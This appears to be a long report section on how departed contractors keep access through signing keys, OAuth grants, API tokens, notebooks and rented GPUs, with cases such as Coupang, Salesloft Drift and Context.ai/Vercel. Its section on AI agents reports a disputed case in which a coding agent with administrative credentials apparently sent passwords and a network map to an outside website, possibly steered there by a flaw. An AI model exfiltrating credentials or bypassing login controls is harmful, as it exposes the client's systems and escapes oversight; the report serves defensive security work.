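The country's science ministry led an investigation by officials and private experts, who published their findings on 10 February 2026. They examined 664.2 billion log entries, according to DigitalToday, a South Korean technology news site. They found that the former developer had forged "electronic access passes", the ministry's term for login tokens, and used an automated program to collect customers' data. His requests came from 2,313 IP addresses.

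Coupang's servers could not check whether the company had issued a token. Its rules required staff to keep signing keys only in a central key management system, but investigators found one on a current developer's laptop. The Asia Business Daily's *Coupang Data Leak of Around 33.67 Million Records* reports that the company also gave developers access to the key system used for the live website. The privacy regulator later found that people could read keys there in plain text even when their work didn't require it, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Coupang Hit with Record Fine*.

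Removing the developer's access to Coupang's key system on his last day would have stopped him from copying a key after that, but he already had one. Only replacing that key would have made his copy useless. Coupang also kept no record of who had received which key, so it would have had trouble working out which ones to replace.

Coupang's monitoring also missed the attack. The company used the same traffic limit for pages with personal information as for ordinary product pages, so the surge in requests didn't trigger an alarm, according to Hwang's DigitalToday report on the regulator's decision. Coupang learned of the breach in November 2025 only because a customer reported a suspicious email. It first told the authorities that 4,536 accounts were affected.

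### When the attack began

Early reports say the attack began in June 2025, while later ones say April. The Korea Times' *You may have been affected by Coupang's data breach* reported soon after the disclosure that the breach was thought to have begun "as early as June". Investigators later found from the logs that the former developer had tested forged tokens from 5 to 20 January 2025 and collected data on a large scale from 14 April to 8 November.

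April is therefore the better date for the start of the leak, and January for the first use of the key. Herald Business reports that Coupang has stressed that it found the breach quickly, within five months. That fits a start in June, but the discovery on 17 November came seven months after 14 April.

The developer's departure date is also uncertain. The regulator put it in December 2024, while teiss, a cybersecurity news site, reports November. Either way, Coupang had at least a few days to replace the key before the first test in January, and more than three months before the large-scale collection began.

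### How much data he reached

The investigators counted 33,673,817 leaked records containing names and email addresses. They also found that the former developer's program had opened the page listing customers' delivery addresses 148,056,502 times, or about 4.4 times for each leaked record. Those pages also held other people's details, since an account can store up to 20 addresses, often those of family and friends, according to Nam's *Korean gov't confirms 33.67 mil. user records leaked in Coupang breach* (2026).

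The privacy regulator's later figure of about 37.5 million is the better estimate of how many people the leak affected. It includes 33.22 million members, leaving out repeated views and people whose data Coupang had already deleted, and at least 4.33 million non-members whose phone numbers appeared on the address pages.

Coupang accepts that the former employee reached more than 33 million accounts, but says he kept data from only about 3,000 and later deleted it. In its *Response to the JIT Report regarding the November 2025 data incident* (2026), Coupang complained that the investigators had reported about 50,000 views of a page showing apartment building entry codes without mentioning that only 2,609 accounts with codes were involved, and said that nobody had found any misuse of the data. Coupang's *Update on the November 29 personal information incident* reports that Mandiant, the security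 firm that also investigated the Akhter case, found the forensic evidence consistent with the 3,000 figure. Mandiant also found that he had reached about 200,000 accounts in Taiwan.

The evidence is consistent with Coupang's account but doesn't prove it. That account rests partly on the word of the former employee, who said he had smashed his laptop and thrown it into a river, where divers later found it. Investigators found that he had written a program that could send the data to a cloud server abroad, but no remaining records showed whether he had used it. About five months of Coupang's web access logs were also missing, because the company had left automatic deletion running after the ministry ordered it to preserve evidence. The lack of known misuse is good news for customers, but it doesn't rule out another copy of the data.

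### The fine and the lawsuits

On 11 June 2026, South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission fined Coupang a record 624.7 billion won ($409 million). The leak accounted for 423.6 billion won of the fine. The other 201.1 billion was for collecting people's online activity without consent, which was unrelated to the signing key (Eom and Kang, 2026, *South Korea fines Coupang record $409 million for data breach*).

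The law at the time allowed a fine of up to 3 per cent of relevant sales. Hwang reports that the regulator based the penalty for the leak on average annual sales of about 30 trillion won, so the fine was roughly 1.4 per cent of those sales. The regulator gave Coupang some credit for compensating its customers. The company had promised them vouchers worth 1.685 trillion won, about four times the fine for the leak, although each customer could spend four fifths of their 50,000 won only on travel and luxury goods.

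Coupang said the decision did not fully reflect the steps it had taken to prevent further harm (Lee, *Coupang pledges legal action against record $409 mil. fine*, 2026). Others questioned the amount, including Jung Yeon-sung, a business professor who called it possibly "somewhat excessive" (quoted in Lee, *Coupang's record privacy fine sparks proportionality debate, investment concerns*, 2026). The previous record was 134.8 billion won, for a leak at the phone company SK Telecom that affected 23.2 million people. Part of the gap between the two fines comes from the law, which ties fines to revenue more than to the number of victims.

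The regulator fined Coupang for leaving keys readable and for failing to replace one after a developer left. The company could be at fault for both even if the developer kept none of the data.

Coupang said on 8 October that it had filed two lawsuits against the fines, as The News International (2026) reported. On 5 November a Seoul court refused to suspend the fine for the leak during the case, reasoning that the company could recover from paying it. The court did temporarily suspend the regulator's orders to improve data protection (Yoon, *Court rejects Coupang's request to suspend execution of breach-related penalty*, 2026). The next day, a different panel suspended the 201.1 billion won fine until 30 days after the first verdict (The Korea Times, *Court suspends $147.74 mil. fine imposed on Coupang*, 2026). In early November the court had not set a date for the first hearing.

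## OAuth grants, connected apps and AI agents

When a contractor connects an outside application to the client's systems, the application's maker usually holds the credentials. In the invented example, the engineer let a meeting-notes assistant read their work documents. This created an OAuth grant, which gave the assistant's maker tokens that the engineer has never seen and can't hand back on their last day.

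### How an application gets access

Google describes the procedure in its guide for developers, and other providers use the same standard with small variations. For the engineer's assistant, it works like this:

1. The assistant's maker registers it with Google and receives an identifier and a secret, which prove to Google that later requests come from the assistant.
2. The engineer clicks "Connect". The assistant sends the engineer's browser to Google with a list of "scopes", the permissions it wants, such as reading files in Google Drive.
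3. Google authenticates the engineer, through the client's identity provider if there is one, and asks the engineer to approve the scopes.
4. Google records the approval and sends the browser back to the assistant with an authorisation code.
5. The maker's server sends Google the code and the secret from step 1, and gets an access token and a refresh token in return.
6. The server sends the access token with each request for a document.
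7. When the access token expires, the server uses the refresh token to get another.

The engineer takes part only in steps 2 and 3, and the identity provider only in step 3. The maker's server can repeat steps 6 and 7 for years without either of them.

Google keeps the record of the grant and the app's developer keeps the refresh token, so wiping the contractor's laptop deletes neither. Desktop programs and command-line tools usually store their tokens on the contractor's computer instead, where malware can copy them.

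### What ends a grant

The steps that an IT department takes when someone leaves have different effects at Google and Microsoft.

| Event | Google Workspace | Microsoft 365 |
|---|---|---|
| The access token expires | The application renews it with the refresh token | The same |
| The application stops using the refresh token | It expires after six months | It expires after 90 days by default |
| The user's password changes | Tokens that give access to mail stop working, but many others don't | The effect depends on the type of application and how the user logged in |
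| An administrator suspends or disables the account | The application loses access, but regains it if an administrator reactivates the account | The application can't get new access tokens |
| Someone revokes the access | The application needs the user's approval again | The user has to log in to the application again |
| An administrator deletes the account | The application can no longer act for the user | The same |

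Changing the password is the least reliable of these steps. Google's *Automatic OAuth 2.0 token revocation upon password change* explains that mail programs such as Apple Mail stop syncing until the user logs in again. The revocation doesn't apply to anything built with Apps Script, Google's tool for automating its applications, even if the script reads mail. Suppose IT resets a departed contractor's password so that a manager can read the mailbox. The contractor's phone stops receiving mail, but an assistant that reads only Drive files keeps working, and so might a script that forwards every message to a private address. In its checklist for departing users, Google tells administrators to review the remaining applications and revoke their access separately.

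Suspending the account works better, but only while the suspension lasts. According to Google's *Suspend a user temporarily*, an administrator can restore the account at any time. Nudge Security's *OAuth grants* (2023) warns that this restores the user's grants too. If IT reactivates the account for an afternoon to retrieve a file, every application that the contractor had allowed to work in the background can read the contractor's data again. The remedy is to delete the grants before suspending the account, which is free but takes time. Nudge Security put the average at ten grants per user and said that removing each one in Google's console takes several clicks, but it sells software that automates the removal, so it has an interest in making the job sound tedious.

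For urgent cases, Microsoft tells administrators to disable the user, revoke the user's refresh tokens and disable the user's devices. One command revokes every refresh token that applications hold for the user, according to Microsoft's developer documentation. The user's earlier approvals stay on record, so a returning contractor can reconnect the same applications by logging in, without reviewing what the applications may read.

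The expiry limits in the table, like GitHub's inactivity rule, don't end access for an application that is still running. Microsoft replaces a refresh token each time an application uses it. Google's limit applies only to unused tokens, according to Unified.to's *Why Google OAuth Returns* (2026), a summary of Google's rules by a company that sells software for connecting applications.

Google has stricter limits in two cases that matter for contract developers. If a contractor writes an application for users outside the organisation and leaves it marked "Testing", its refresh tokens normally last seven days. Clients that use Google Cloud can also make people log in again after a set period of one to 24 hours before any application can use their cloud permissions. Once the client disables the contractor's central account, nobody can complete that login, and the application's requests fail.

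All of this applies only if the grant is on an account the client controls. If the client shared a folder with the engineer's private Google account, the engineer's grant to the assistant is on that private account, and the client cannot see or revoke it. The client can stop sharing the folder, which cuts off both the engineer and the assistant. The assistant's maker may still have copies of documents the assistant has already read, and revoking a grant does not delete them.

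### Permission that belongs to the application

Some applications have their own permission to access data, which remains when any one user leaves. Google's *How authorized access works* distinguishes applications that individual users connect from those that an administrator connects for everyone in the organisation, using TripIt, a travel planner, as its example. If an administrator lets such an application read all calendars and a contractor then leaves, the application loses access to the contractor's calendar but can still read everyone else's.

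Microsoft 365 makes a similar distinction. With a "delegated" permission, an application acts for a logged-in user and can do no more than that user can. With an "application" permission, which an administrator must approve, the application logs in as itself with its own secret or certificate. Disabling a user doesn't affect this access, and a contractor who copied the secret can keep using it, as with a cloud key.

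On Slack, a workplace chat service, an application with a user token acts as a particular person and loses access when an administrator deactivates that person's account. A bot token belongs to the application, so it keeps working after the person who installed the application has left. By default, neither type expires.

A former contractor can sometimes use the access granted to an application without having any of its tokens. Suppose a contractor sets up a reporting tool that copies the client's sales records every night, and registers as the tool's administrator with a private email address. The client's own administrator approves the connection. After the contract ends, the contractor can still log in to the reporting tool and read each night's copy, while the client's logs show only the tool's usual activity.

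### Integrations that nobody owns

A connection like the one to the reporting tool is called an integration. Contractors often build integrations because connecting two systems is a short, self-contained project. The integration is supposed to run for years after the project ends, but the contract may not name anyone to maintain it.

If the integration runs on the contractor's own grant, it breaks when the client disables the contractor's account. Once the sales team complains that its figures are out of date, IT may reactivate the account to restore them quickly, which on Google Workspace also restores the contractor's other grants. Reconnecting the integration through a service account with a named owner would be safer but takes longer.

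If the integration runs on the application's own permission, it keeps working after the contractor leaves, so the departure gives nobody a reason to look at it. An administrator who finds it two years later can't easily tell whether anyone still needs it. Removing it might stop the monthly invoices, and the administrator would be blamed, whereas leaving it alone causes no visible problem. The contractor is best placed to explain it, so the client should ask before the contractor's last day what each integration does, who relies on it and whose account it uses.

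### Salesloft Drift

Leaving integrations alone is risky because someone may steal their tokens from the application's maker. This happened in August 2025 to customers of Salesloft, a US sales software company, though the theft did not begin with a departed contractor.

Salesloft's product Drift runs chatbots on companies' websites. Many customers had connected it to Salesforce, where they keep records of their own customers, and Drift stored the tokens for those connections. Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft* reports the company's finding that thieves had access to Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June 2025, and that they downloaded code and added a guest user there. They then entered Drift's Amazon Web Services systems and took the customers' OAuth tokens.

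*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), Google's account of the attack, describes how the thieves used the tokens to export large amounts of data from customers' Salesforce systems from about 8 August until at least 18 August. They searched the data for more credentials, including AWS access keys and passwords. On 20 August Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active tokens. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 organisations that might be affected. The victims included security companies such as Cloudflare, Palo Alto Networks and Zscaler.

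Salesloft's notice of 20 August asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce but did not mention the token theft, according to the security news site KrebsOnSecurity (2025). A customer could easily have taken the notice for routine maintenance. Until Google published its warning six days later, customers had little reason to replace the AWS keys and passwords that the thieves had been looking for, and revoking Drift's tokens did not disable those credentials.

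Salesloft also indicated at first that customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce were safe. On 28 August Google reported that the thieves had also taken tokens for Drift's email integration and used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google then revoked those tokens, so the revocation on 20 August had probably not covered them. Google also advised customers to treat every token stored in Drift or connected to it as potentially stolen.

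The thieves didn't need anyone at the victim companies to log in or click anything. A company that had tried Drift for a month and forgotten to disconnect it would have been as exposed as one that used it daily, and would have taken longer to realise that Salesloft's notice applied to it.

### Vercel and Context.ai

The victims in the Drift case knew Salesloft as a supplier. But in 2026, an intruder got into the systems of Vercel, which hosts websites and web applications, through the tokens of a company that Vercel was not a customer of. Neither case began with a departed contractor.

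In June 2025 Context.ai released an "AI Office Suite" whose AI agents could create documents and act in a user's other applications. According to Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026), at least one Vercel employee signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions. In March 2026 Context.ai found an intruder in its AWS systems. It hired the security firm CrowdStrike, informed one customer and shut down the product. On 19 April it announced that the intruder had probably also taken some users' OAuth tokens and appeared to have used one to enter Vercel's Google Workspace.

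Trend Micro, a security company, traces the breach to a malware infection at Context.ai in about February. It reports that Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, confirmed the chain of events. The intruder went from Google Workspace into Vercel's internal systems and the environment variables of some customers' projects. Environment variables are settings that a program reads when it starts, and they often include passwords and keys. Vercel later found a few more compromised accounts, as well as some breached customer accounts that seemed unrelated to Context.ai, according to TechNadu's *Vercel Investigation Discovers More Compromised Accounts in Context.ai Breach*.

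Shutting down a product does not cancel the tokens its users granted. Google still has the grants on record, and someone who has stolen both the tokens and the application's secret can keep using the tokens. Context.ai said the theft happened before the shutdown but did not say when the intruder entered Vercel's systems, so it is unclear whether the product had already been shut down when the intruder used the token.

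Context.ai added that Vercel's settings appeared to have let the employee grant such broad access. Context.ai had a motive to share the blame for its own breach, but the point is sound. Google and Microsoft both let administrators require approval before a user connects a new application. With that setting on, somebody at Vercel would have had to consider whether one person's document tool needed all those permissions. Context.ai wasn't a Vercel supplier, so a list of suppliers would not have revealed the connection. Vercel would have had to review the grants in its Google Workspace to find it.

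Disabling an employee's account protects against this kind of theft. If the Vercel employee had left and Vercel had suspended the account, the stolen token would not have worked. A contractor's grant is most dangerous while the account is active, which includes the weeks after the contract ends if nobody has reported the departure.

### AI agents that hold a contractor's credentials

Context.ai's tool needed broad permissions because it offered AI agents, programs in which an AI model carries out a task by taking actions itself, such as editing files or running commands. Contractors increasingly bring their own agents, and how they connect those agents matters a lot to the client.

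If a contractor connects an agent through OAuth, the client's administrator can see the grant and revoke it. But many agents run on the contractor's laptop, where they can use whatever the contractor can. The contractor may paste a password into the conversation, or the agent may find a key in a settings file while debugging an error. The agent then logs in with the contractor's credentials, and the client's systems usually record its actions as the contractor's.

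The agent can also copy the keys it reads. Most agents send the text they are working on to an AI company's servers, so a key may end up in a stored conversation there. The agent may also write the key into a script or send it to another service it uses for the task. On the last day, the contractor can delete the agent in good faith and leave these copies behind. The client has no account at the AI company, and the contractor may not know that the agent ever read the key.

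### The report about a Pentagon system

A disputed report describes a similar case on a US military network, though the contractor involved was still at work. Constantin (2026), in *Accenture contractor's Claude agent ran on a Pentagon network*, summarises a WIRED article by Vittoria Elliott, published on 29 October 2026. Elliott's sources said that a contractor at the consulting firm Accenture had connected a sensitive Pentagon system to a personal account with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The agent then reportedly ran on a Defense Department network for two months.

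According to the sources, the contractor gave the agent login credentials so that it could write code and set up cloud servers. The credentials gave the agent administrative access and a way around the normal login controls. The system holds sensitive but unclassified information, and several intelligence agencies use it. The agent needed internet access for its work, and appears to have sent credentials, passwords and a map of the network to an outside website. WIRED did not name the site, but reported that NIST had flagged it as high risk. A flaw in the site could let hackers steer a coding agent into stealing credentials.

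Accenture told WIRED that the allegations had been "thoroughly and independently investigated and found to be without merit". It said it had met all its legal and contractual obligations, which would include the duty to report security incidents within 72 hours. WIRED's sources said that Accenture had not initially reported this incident to the government. Accenture did not say who had carried out the investigation, WIRED did not name its sources, and the Defense Department declined to comment, so outsiders can't tell which account is right.

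If the sources are right, disabling the contractor's account would have stopped the agent from logging in with it, but would not have disabled any other passwords the agent had sent to the website. Someone would have had to identify those passwords from the agent's records and change each one. An agent with administrative access can also create accounts, keys and servers faster than its user can track them, which gives the client more reason to search its logs for whatever the contractor's account created.

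### Giving an agent its own account

A client that wants contractors to use agents can give each agent its own account, with fewer permissions than the contractor has and the same end date as the contract. The logs then show which of the two made a change, and an administrator can stop the agent without locking out the contractor. But somebody has to be responsible for the agent's account, or it becomes another service account that stays active after the person who requested it has left.

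An OAuth extension called token exchange, which the Internet Engineering Task Force published in 2020, allows a token to name both a user and the AI agent acting for that user. A system that receives the token can record both names and apply different rules to the agent. This works only where the client company's applications support it, and a contractor can still paste a password into a conversation with the agent.

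## Model hubs, experiment trackers, notebooks and rented GPUs

Machine learning teams rely on several tools that IT departments rarely manage. Researchers often open the accounts themselves, and contractors bring accounts they already use for other clients. The most valuable thing in these tools is usually a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who copies the weights and the code that runs them has a working model that the client can't switch off.

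| Tool | What it does | What a leftover credential may reach |
|---|---|---|
| Model hub | Stores and shares models and datasets | Private weights, datasets and code, which a credential with write access can also replace |
| Experiment tracker | Records the settings and results of each training run | Training logs, code and any data or weights the team uploaded |
| Notebook | Runs code in a web page and saves the results beside it | Whatever the account running the notebook can read, including other keys |
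| Rented GPU server | Supplies processors for training and running models | Computing time, and the weights, data and keys on its disks |

### Hugging Face tokens

Hugging Face runs the best-known model hub, with more than two million public models. Teams also keep private models and datasets there. As on GitHub, contractors usually use one personal account to join several clients' organisations. Their programs log in with tokens, which come in three types, according to Hugging Face's *User access tokens*.

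A Hugging Face read token lets a program download everything the token's owner can open, including the private models of every organisation the owner belongs to. A write token also lets the program upload and change files wherever the owner can. A fine-grained token covers only the organisations or models that the owner selects. When Hugging Face introduced fine-grained tokens, it recommended them for work with an outside organisation.

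All three types of token are limited by their owner's role in an organisation. The roles are read, contributor, write and admin, and a contributor can normally change only the repositories they created. If the client gives a contractor the read role, even the contractor's write token can only download the client's models. The role is the simplest protection because the client sets it, while the contractor chooses the token.

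### What a client's administrators can block

Hugging Face's *Tokens Management* explains that clients on a paid plan can list the tokens that access their organisation and set rules for them. By default, the organisation accepts every type of token. A client can restrict it to fine-grained tokens, or require an administrator to approve each fine-grained token before it works. Administrators can see the names people gave their tokens only while the approval rule is on. This helps when someone leaves, because a name like "nightly-eval" may be the best clue to what will break.

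An administrator can cut off a single token by denying or revoking it. Denial is part of the approval process, and an administrator can reverse it. Revocation requires the more expensive Enterprise plan but works whatever the rules are. Nobody can undo a revocation, so the contractor would have to delete the token and create another to regain access.

Both actions affect only the client's own organisation, so the token still works for the contractor's other clients. To disable it everywhere, someone has to submit the full token to Hugging Face's revocation service, which, like GitHub's, is open to anyone. Hugging Face emails the owner, who has to create a new token. The service gives the same response whether or not a token exists, so a thief can't use it to test stolen tokens.

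### When a contractor leaves a Hugging Face organisation

Removing the contractor from the organisation ends their tokens' access to the client's private models, because that access depends on membership. The tokens still exist, and any that the client has not revoked will presumably regain access if the client invites the contractor back, as they do on GitHub.

A client that relies on disabling the contractor's central account may never remove the contractor from the service itself. The result depends on the type of single sign-on and whether the client also uses SCIM.

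| How the contractor joined | Plan | When the client disables the central account | What is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without single sign-on | Any | Nothing changes on Hugging Face | Membership, account and tokens |
| Basic single sign-on | Team or Enterprise | Browser access ends when the session runs out, after seven days by default | Membership and account, and possibly working tokens |
| Basic single sign-on with SCIM | Enterprise | Hugging Face ends the membership | The personal account and its tokens, without access to the client's private files |
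| Managed single sign-on with SCIM | Enterprise Plus | Hugging Face deactivates the account | The content the contractor created |
| As an external collaborator | Team or Enterprise | Nothing changes on Hugging Face | Membership, account and tokens |

Basic single sign-on adds a check before people can access the client's Hugging Face organisation, but they keep their own Hugging Face logins. Hugging Face's *Single Sign-On (SSO)* gives a seven-day limit for sessions and doesn't mention tokens. A client should therefore assume that a contractor's tokens keep working until it removes the contractor from the organisation. A client moving many people to single sign-on can also let members skip the check until the client makes it compulsory.

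Hugging Face offers external collaborator status for outsiders whom the client's identity provider doesn't cover, including many contractors. These collaborators never go through the identity provider's check, so someone has to remove them by hand, as with outside collaborators on GitHub.

Managed single sign-on suits contract work better because the client owns the contractor's account. Hugging Face's *Managed SSO* explains that the account can't join other organisations or publish under the person's own name. A contractor would need a separate account for other clients, so a token stolen from one client's server wouldn't give access to another client's models.

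The risk with managed accounts is losing content when they are deleted. According to Hugging Face's *User Provisioning (SCIM)*, a request that sets "active" to false is reversible and keeps the contractor's account and content, but a delete request permanently destroys the account and everything the contractor created. Managed users can create content only inside the client's organisation, so this could include models the client still uses. Entra ID eventually sends a delete request automatically after an administrator deletes the central account, so the client should copy anything it needs to another account before deleting the central one.

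### Programs that depend on a contractor's token

Some models on the hub are "gated", so people must request access before they can download them. For a program that needs a gated model, Hugging Face suggests that a member of the organisation request access and then create a fine-grained token for the program. If that member is a contractor, the client's product will still depend on their personal account after the contract ends. The contractor might delete the token while tidying up, without knowing that the product still uses it.

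Revoking a token may not cause a failure until weeks later. AWS's *Hugging Face Hub model deployment failures* describes programs that run on a cluster, a group of servers that work together. Each copy of the program downloads the model when it starts. If someone has revoked the token, the download fails and the program keeps restarting. Copies that are already running have the model and keep working, so the trouble may begin only when a server restarts or the client adds more servers.

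In June 2026 Hugging Face introduced two features that reduce this dependence (*Changelog*, 2026). Enterprise clients can create service accounts that belong to the organisation and keep working when people leave. Systems that build and publish software automatically can also upload models without a stored token, because they authenticate at the start of each run and receive a short-lived one. The service accounts still use ordinary tokens, though, so the client should replace any that a departing contractor may have copied.

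### Weights & Biases and other experiment trackers

A training script sends measurements, such as the model's error rate, to an experiment tracker so that a team can compare hundreds of runs without keeping notes by hand. Weights & Biases, a widely used tracker, records code and system measurements by default, but not examples from the dataset. Teams can choose to upload more, including training data and saved weights. Even without those, a competitor might learn from the logs which methods the client tried and which failed.

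Weights & Biases issues API keys to people and to service accounts. Administrators and members manage keys on the same settings page, where they see only the keys they have permission to see. A contractor can revoke their own keys, and a team administrator can remove the contractor from the team. Weights & Biases' *How can I rotate or revoke access?* advises removing the old key last when replacing it, the same order as for a cloud key.

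Removing someone from a team and deactivating their account are separate steps, and either may leave the person's keys working. An administrator can check the list of keys afterwards and delete any that remain, which takes about a minute. If a script on the client's server still contains one of the contractor's old keys, the administrator can also test that key with a harmless request.

Service accounts need more care because their keys can give wider access. According to Weights & Biases' *Use service accounts to automate workflows*, an account created for the whole organisation can read and change projects throughout it, while one created for a team is limited to that team's projects. Neither takes up a paid seat, so no licence bill prompts anyone to check whether the account is still needed.

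A script that uses a service account can label its runs with a person's name. The name comes from a setting in the script, so it is weak evidence of who ran the script. If a former contractor kept the account's key and the old script, new runs could appear under a current colleague's name.

Comet, a competitor to Weights & Biases, gives every service account the same permissions as an organisation administrator, according to Comet's *Service accounts*. Anyone with a forgotten Comet key can therefore read and change every workspace, whereas a Weights & Biases key could be limited to a team. In ZenML, which runs the successive steps of machine learning jobs, an administrator can switch off a service account, but its keys work again as soon as someone switches it back on. ZenML's *Service Accounts* doesn't recommend any further check at that point. Deleting the account removes its keys permanently.

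Deepgram, which sells speech recognition, has the strictest rule. When a client removes someone from a project, all of that person's keys stop working at once, according to Deepgram's *Safely Removing Team Members With Active API Keys*. This leaves no forgotten keys, but any product that runs on one of that person's keys fails immediately. Deepgram therefore tells clients to move their programs to new keys first, unless the removal is urgent.

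### Keys saved in notebooks

A notebook is a document that mixes text, code and the code's results in a series of cells. Researchers like being able to run and revise one cell at a time, but the format also makes keys easy to leak. For *Leaking Secrets in the Age of AI*, Wiz spent a month in 2025 scanning thousands of public code repositories and found hundreds of working keys and passwords. Notebooks contained more of them than any other type of file. Hugging Face tokens were the most common kind in notebooks, followed by keys for Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service and for Weights & Biases.

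Sometimes the author had pasted a key into a cell. Other keys leaked through saved output, which is harder to notice. One developer followed the usual advice and loaded the key from a separate settings file, but then displayed the settings to check them and published the notebook with that output saved in it. Certain diagnostic commands also print keys among dozens of other settings, where few people would spot them. Clearing the output before sharing a notebook prevents this, but if a version containing the key is already in the repository's history, the client has to revoke the key.

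Contractors may also keep notebooks in personal accounts on Google Colab or Kaggle, which run them on Google's computers. A contractor might copy a client's notebook there to use a free GPU. The copy stays in the personal account after the contract ends, with its code and saved results, and the client has no way to search for it. Colab can also store keys in the contractor's Google account, separately from the notebooks, so that several notebooks can use them.

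Replacing a key in one of these services may not remove the old one immediately. In a Hugging Face forum thread, *Error 403! What to do about it?*, one user reported that Colab kept using an earlier read token after they entered a write token. Blocking the notebook's access to all stored keys and deleting the temporary machine that Colab had assigned solved the problem. This is only one report, but it is a good reason to revoke a token at Hugging Face instead of trying to erase it everywhere someone has used it.

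### Notebook servers with their own token

Many teams run notebooks on their own machines with Jupyter, a program that opens them in a browser. By default, Jupyter creates a random token when it starts and prints a web address that contains it. Anyone who has that address and can reach the machine over the network can open the notebooks. Jupyter doesn't check the token with the client's identity provider, so disabling the contractor's central account doesn't invalidate the address.

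The token changes when the server restarts, but a server running a three-week training job may not restart for a long time. Some teams also set a permanent password or token to avoid sending out new addresses. The contractor then has a shared password or token that may not appear on any list.

Jupyter runs code with the permissions of the account that started it, and it normally also offers a command line. If a colleague started the server under their own account, a former contractor who opens the server's address can read that colleague's files and use the keys in them. Logs on other systems will attribute any use of those keys to the colleague.

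Restarting the server with a new token blocks new visits through the old address. An administrator should also check for a fixed password and for jobs the contractor left running. Larger teams can use JupyterHub, which gives each person a separate server and can require a login through the identity provider. The administrator still has to stop the contractor's server when the contract ends, because disabling the login may not stop a program that is already running.

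### GPU servers rented on a personal card

A researcher can often rent a GPU in minutes with an email address and a payment card. When the hypothetical engineer did this and claimed the money back, the client paid for the server but never became the rental company's customer. The rental company therefore has no reason to let the client log in, or even to tell the client whether the server still exists.

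It would be better to invite the engineer into an account the client owns, but removing them later might not end all their access. Vultr, which rents out GPU servers, says that someone removed from an organisation immediately loses access to its resources but keeps their personal Vultr account, their credentials and any servers they rented themselves. Clients can also create accounts for programs, and Vultr notes that a key for such an account never expires unless someone sets an expiry date. As with cloud keys, a contractor's copy could still work after they are removed.

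Leftover access to a GPU account can cost the client money even if its data is worthless to an intruder. Suppose a server has eight GPUs that rent for $3 an hour each. If someone starts it at 6 p.m. on Friday and the team returns at 9 a.m. on Monday, it will have run for 63 hours and cost 8 × $3 × 63 = $1,512. Ten such servers would cost $15,120. A spending limit on the account reduces the loss, and an alert whenever a server starts may help the team stop it sooner.

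### SSH keys, machine images and storage volumes

GPU rental companies usually copy the public SSH keys saved in a customer's account onto each new server. Deleting a contractor's key from the account keeps it off future servers but generally doesn't remove it from servers that are already running.

A machine image, the saved copy of a disk from which a team starts new servers, can bring back a contractor's SSH key and may contain other credentials. The command-line tools for Hugging Face and Weights & Biases save a key in the user's home folder at login, and an image of the whole disk includes that folder. Every server started from the image then has a copy of the key that works until someone revokes it.

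Deleting the one file that everybody knows contains a key is unlikely to remove every copy from a machine. In 2025 a malicious program called Shai-Hulud 2 spread through packages of JavaScript code and searched the machines that installed them for secrets such as keys. The security company GitGuardian analysed the data stolen from 6,943 machines. Its report, *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), counts 33,185 different secrets, at least 3,760 of which still worked. Each working secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine, including settings files and the caches of programming tools. Most of these machines were servers that build and test software, so a GPU server may hold more copies or fewer.

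Idle GPUs are expensive, so many companies rent out storage volumes separately, which lets customers delete a server and keep their weights and data. Whoever controls the account can attach the volume to a new server a year later and resume training where it stopped.

An administrator can list and delete a volume in the client's account, but if the volume is in the contractor's account, the client has to ask the contractor to do it. The contractor may have forgotten the volume too, and might delete it without warning after seeing the charge on a card statement. That could destroy the client's only copy of the results of a month's training. The client should have the files moved to its own storage before the contractor's last day, then ask the contractor to delete the volume and any images.

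### Lasso's search for exposed tokens

Several security companies have measured how often keys for these tools end up in public. They count all exposed keys, many of which belong to people who still work for the organisation, so the results don't measure how many departed contractors still have access. They do show what a stranger could do with a forgotten key.

Lasso Security, an Israeli company, ran one of the first such searches in November 2023 (Lanyado, 2023, *+1500 HuggingFace API Tokens were exposed*). Its researchers searched GitHub and Hugging Face for text in the format of a Hugging Face token. GitHub showed only the first 100 results of any search, so they searched separately for each possible pair of opening letters. They sent every token they found to a Hugging Face service that reports whether a token works, who owns it and which organisations the owner belongs to.

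They found 1,681 working tokens, which gave access to the accounts of 723 organisations, including Google, Meta and Microsoft. Of those tokens, 655 had write permission, and 77 of the 655 could write to an organisation's files. TechTarget's *Exposed Hugging Face API tokens jeopardized GenAI models* describes the 655 as organisations' tokens, but Lanyado counted them as users' tokens. The difference matters because fewer than one in 20 of the working tokens could change anything an organisation owned.

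Those 77 gave the researchers control over the pages for Meta's Llama 2 and two other popular models, BLOOM and Pythia. To prove it, the team created an empty model called "test" in Meta's organisation. An attacker could have replaced a real model with one containing malicious code, as was also possible through Microsoft's exposed storage link. Lanyado also reported that the tokens gave access to more than 10,000 private models and allowed changes to 14 datasets with tens or hundreds of thousands of downloads a month.

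The team also found a fault in an older type of token. Hugging Face had retired tokens that belonged to whole organisations, and its software library, which runs on the user's own computer, blocked their use. When the researchers altered the library, Hugging Face's servers still accepted the tokens for reading, which let them download a private Microsoft model. A client company that hears a type of key has been retired should ask whether the server now rejects it.

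These figures describe the hub as it was in 2023. Hugging Face closed the fault and told TechTarget that it had invalidated every token the researchers found. Many of the organisations had revoked their tokens on the day Lasso told them. Hugging Face has since added fine-grained tokens, approval rules and the public revocation service, but an organisation that keeps the default settings still accepts a contractor's ordinary write token.

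### Later scans

Wiz's *Exposure Report* covers a narrower group, the private AI companies on the *Forbes* AI 50 list in 2025. Of those with any presence on GitHub, 65 per cent had leaked at least one key or password that Wiz confirmed was real. The researchers also searched deleted copies of repositories, old versions of files and the personal repositories of people who seemed to work at the companies. They found a leak even at a company with no public repositories.

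At another company, which Wiz did not name, a Hugging Face token in a deleted copy of a repository gave access to about 1,000 private models. Employees' Weights & Biases keys exposed the training data for many of the company's private models. Almost half of Wiz's warnings to the companies it studied either failed to reach anyone or got no reply.

The 65 per cent share of companies is high partly because Wiz searched thoroughly and counted any company with at least one leaked key. Companies with hundreds of engineers also have more chances to leak one. Wiz's earlier scan of public repositories is more useful for judging the risk from contractors. It found that 56 per cent of the secrets that could affect a company were in employees' personal repositories. Contractors keep their personal repositories when they leave, and the client can't delete files there and may not be able to see them.

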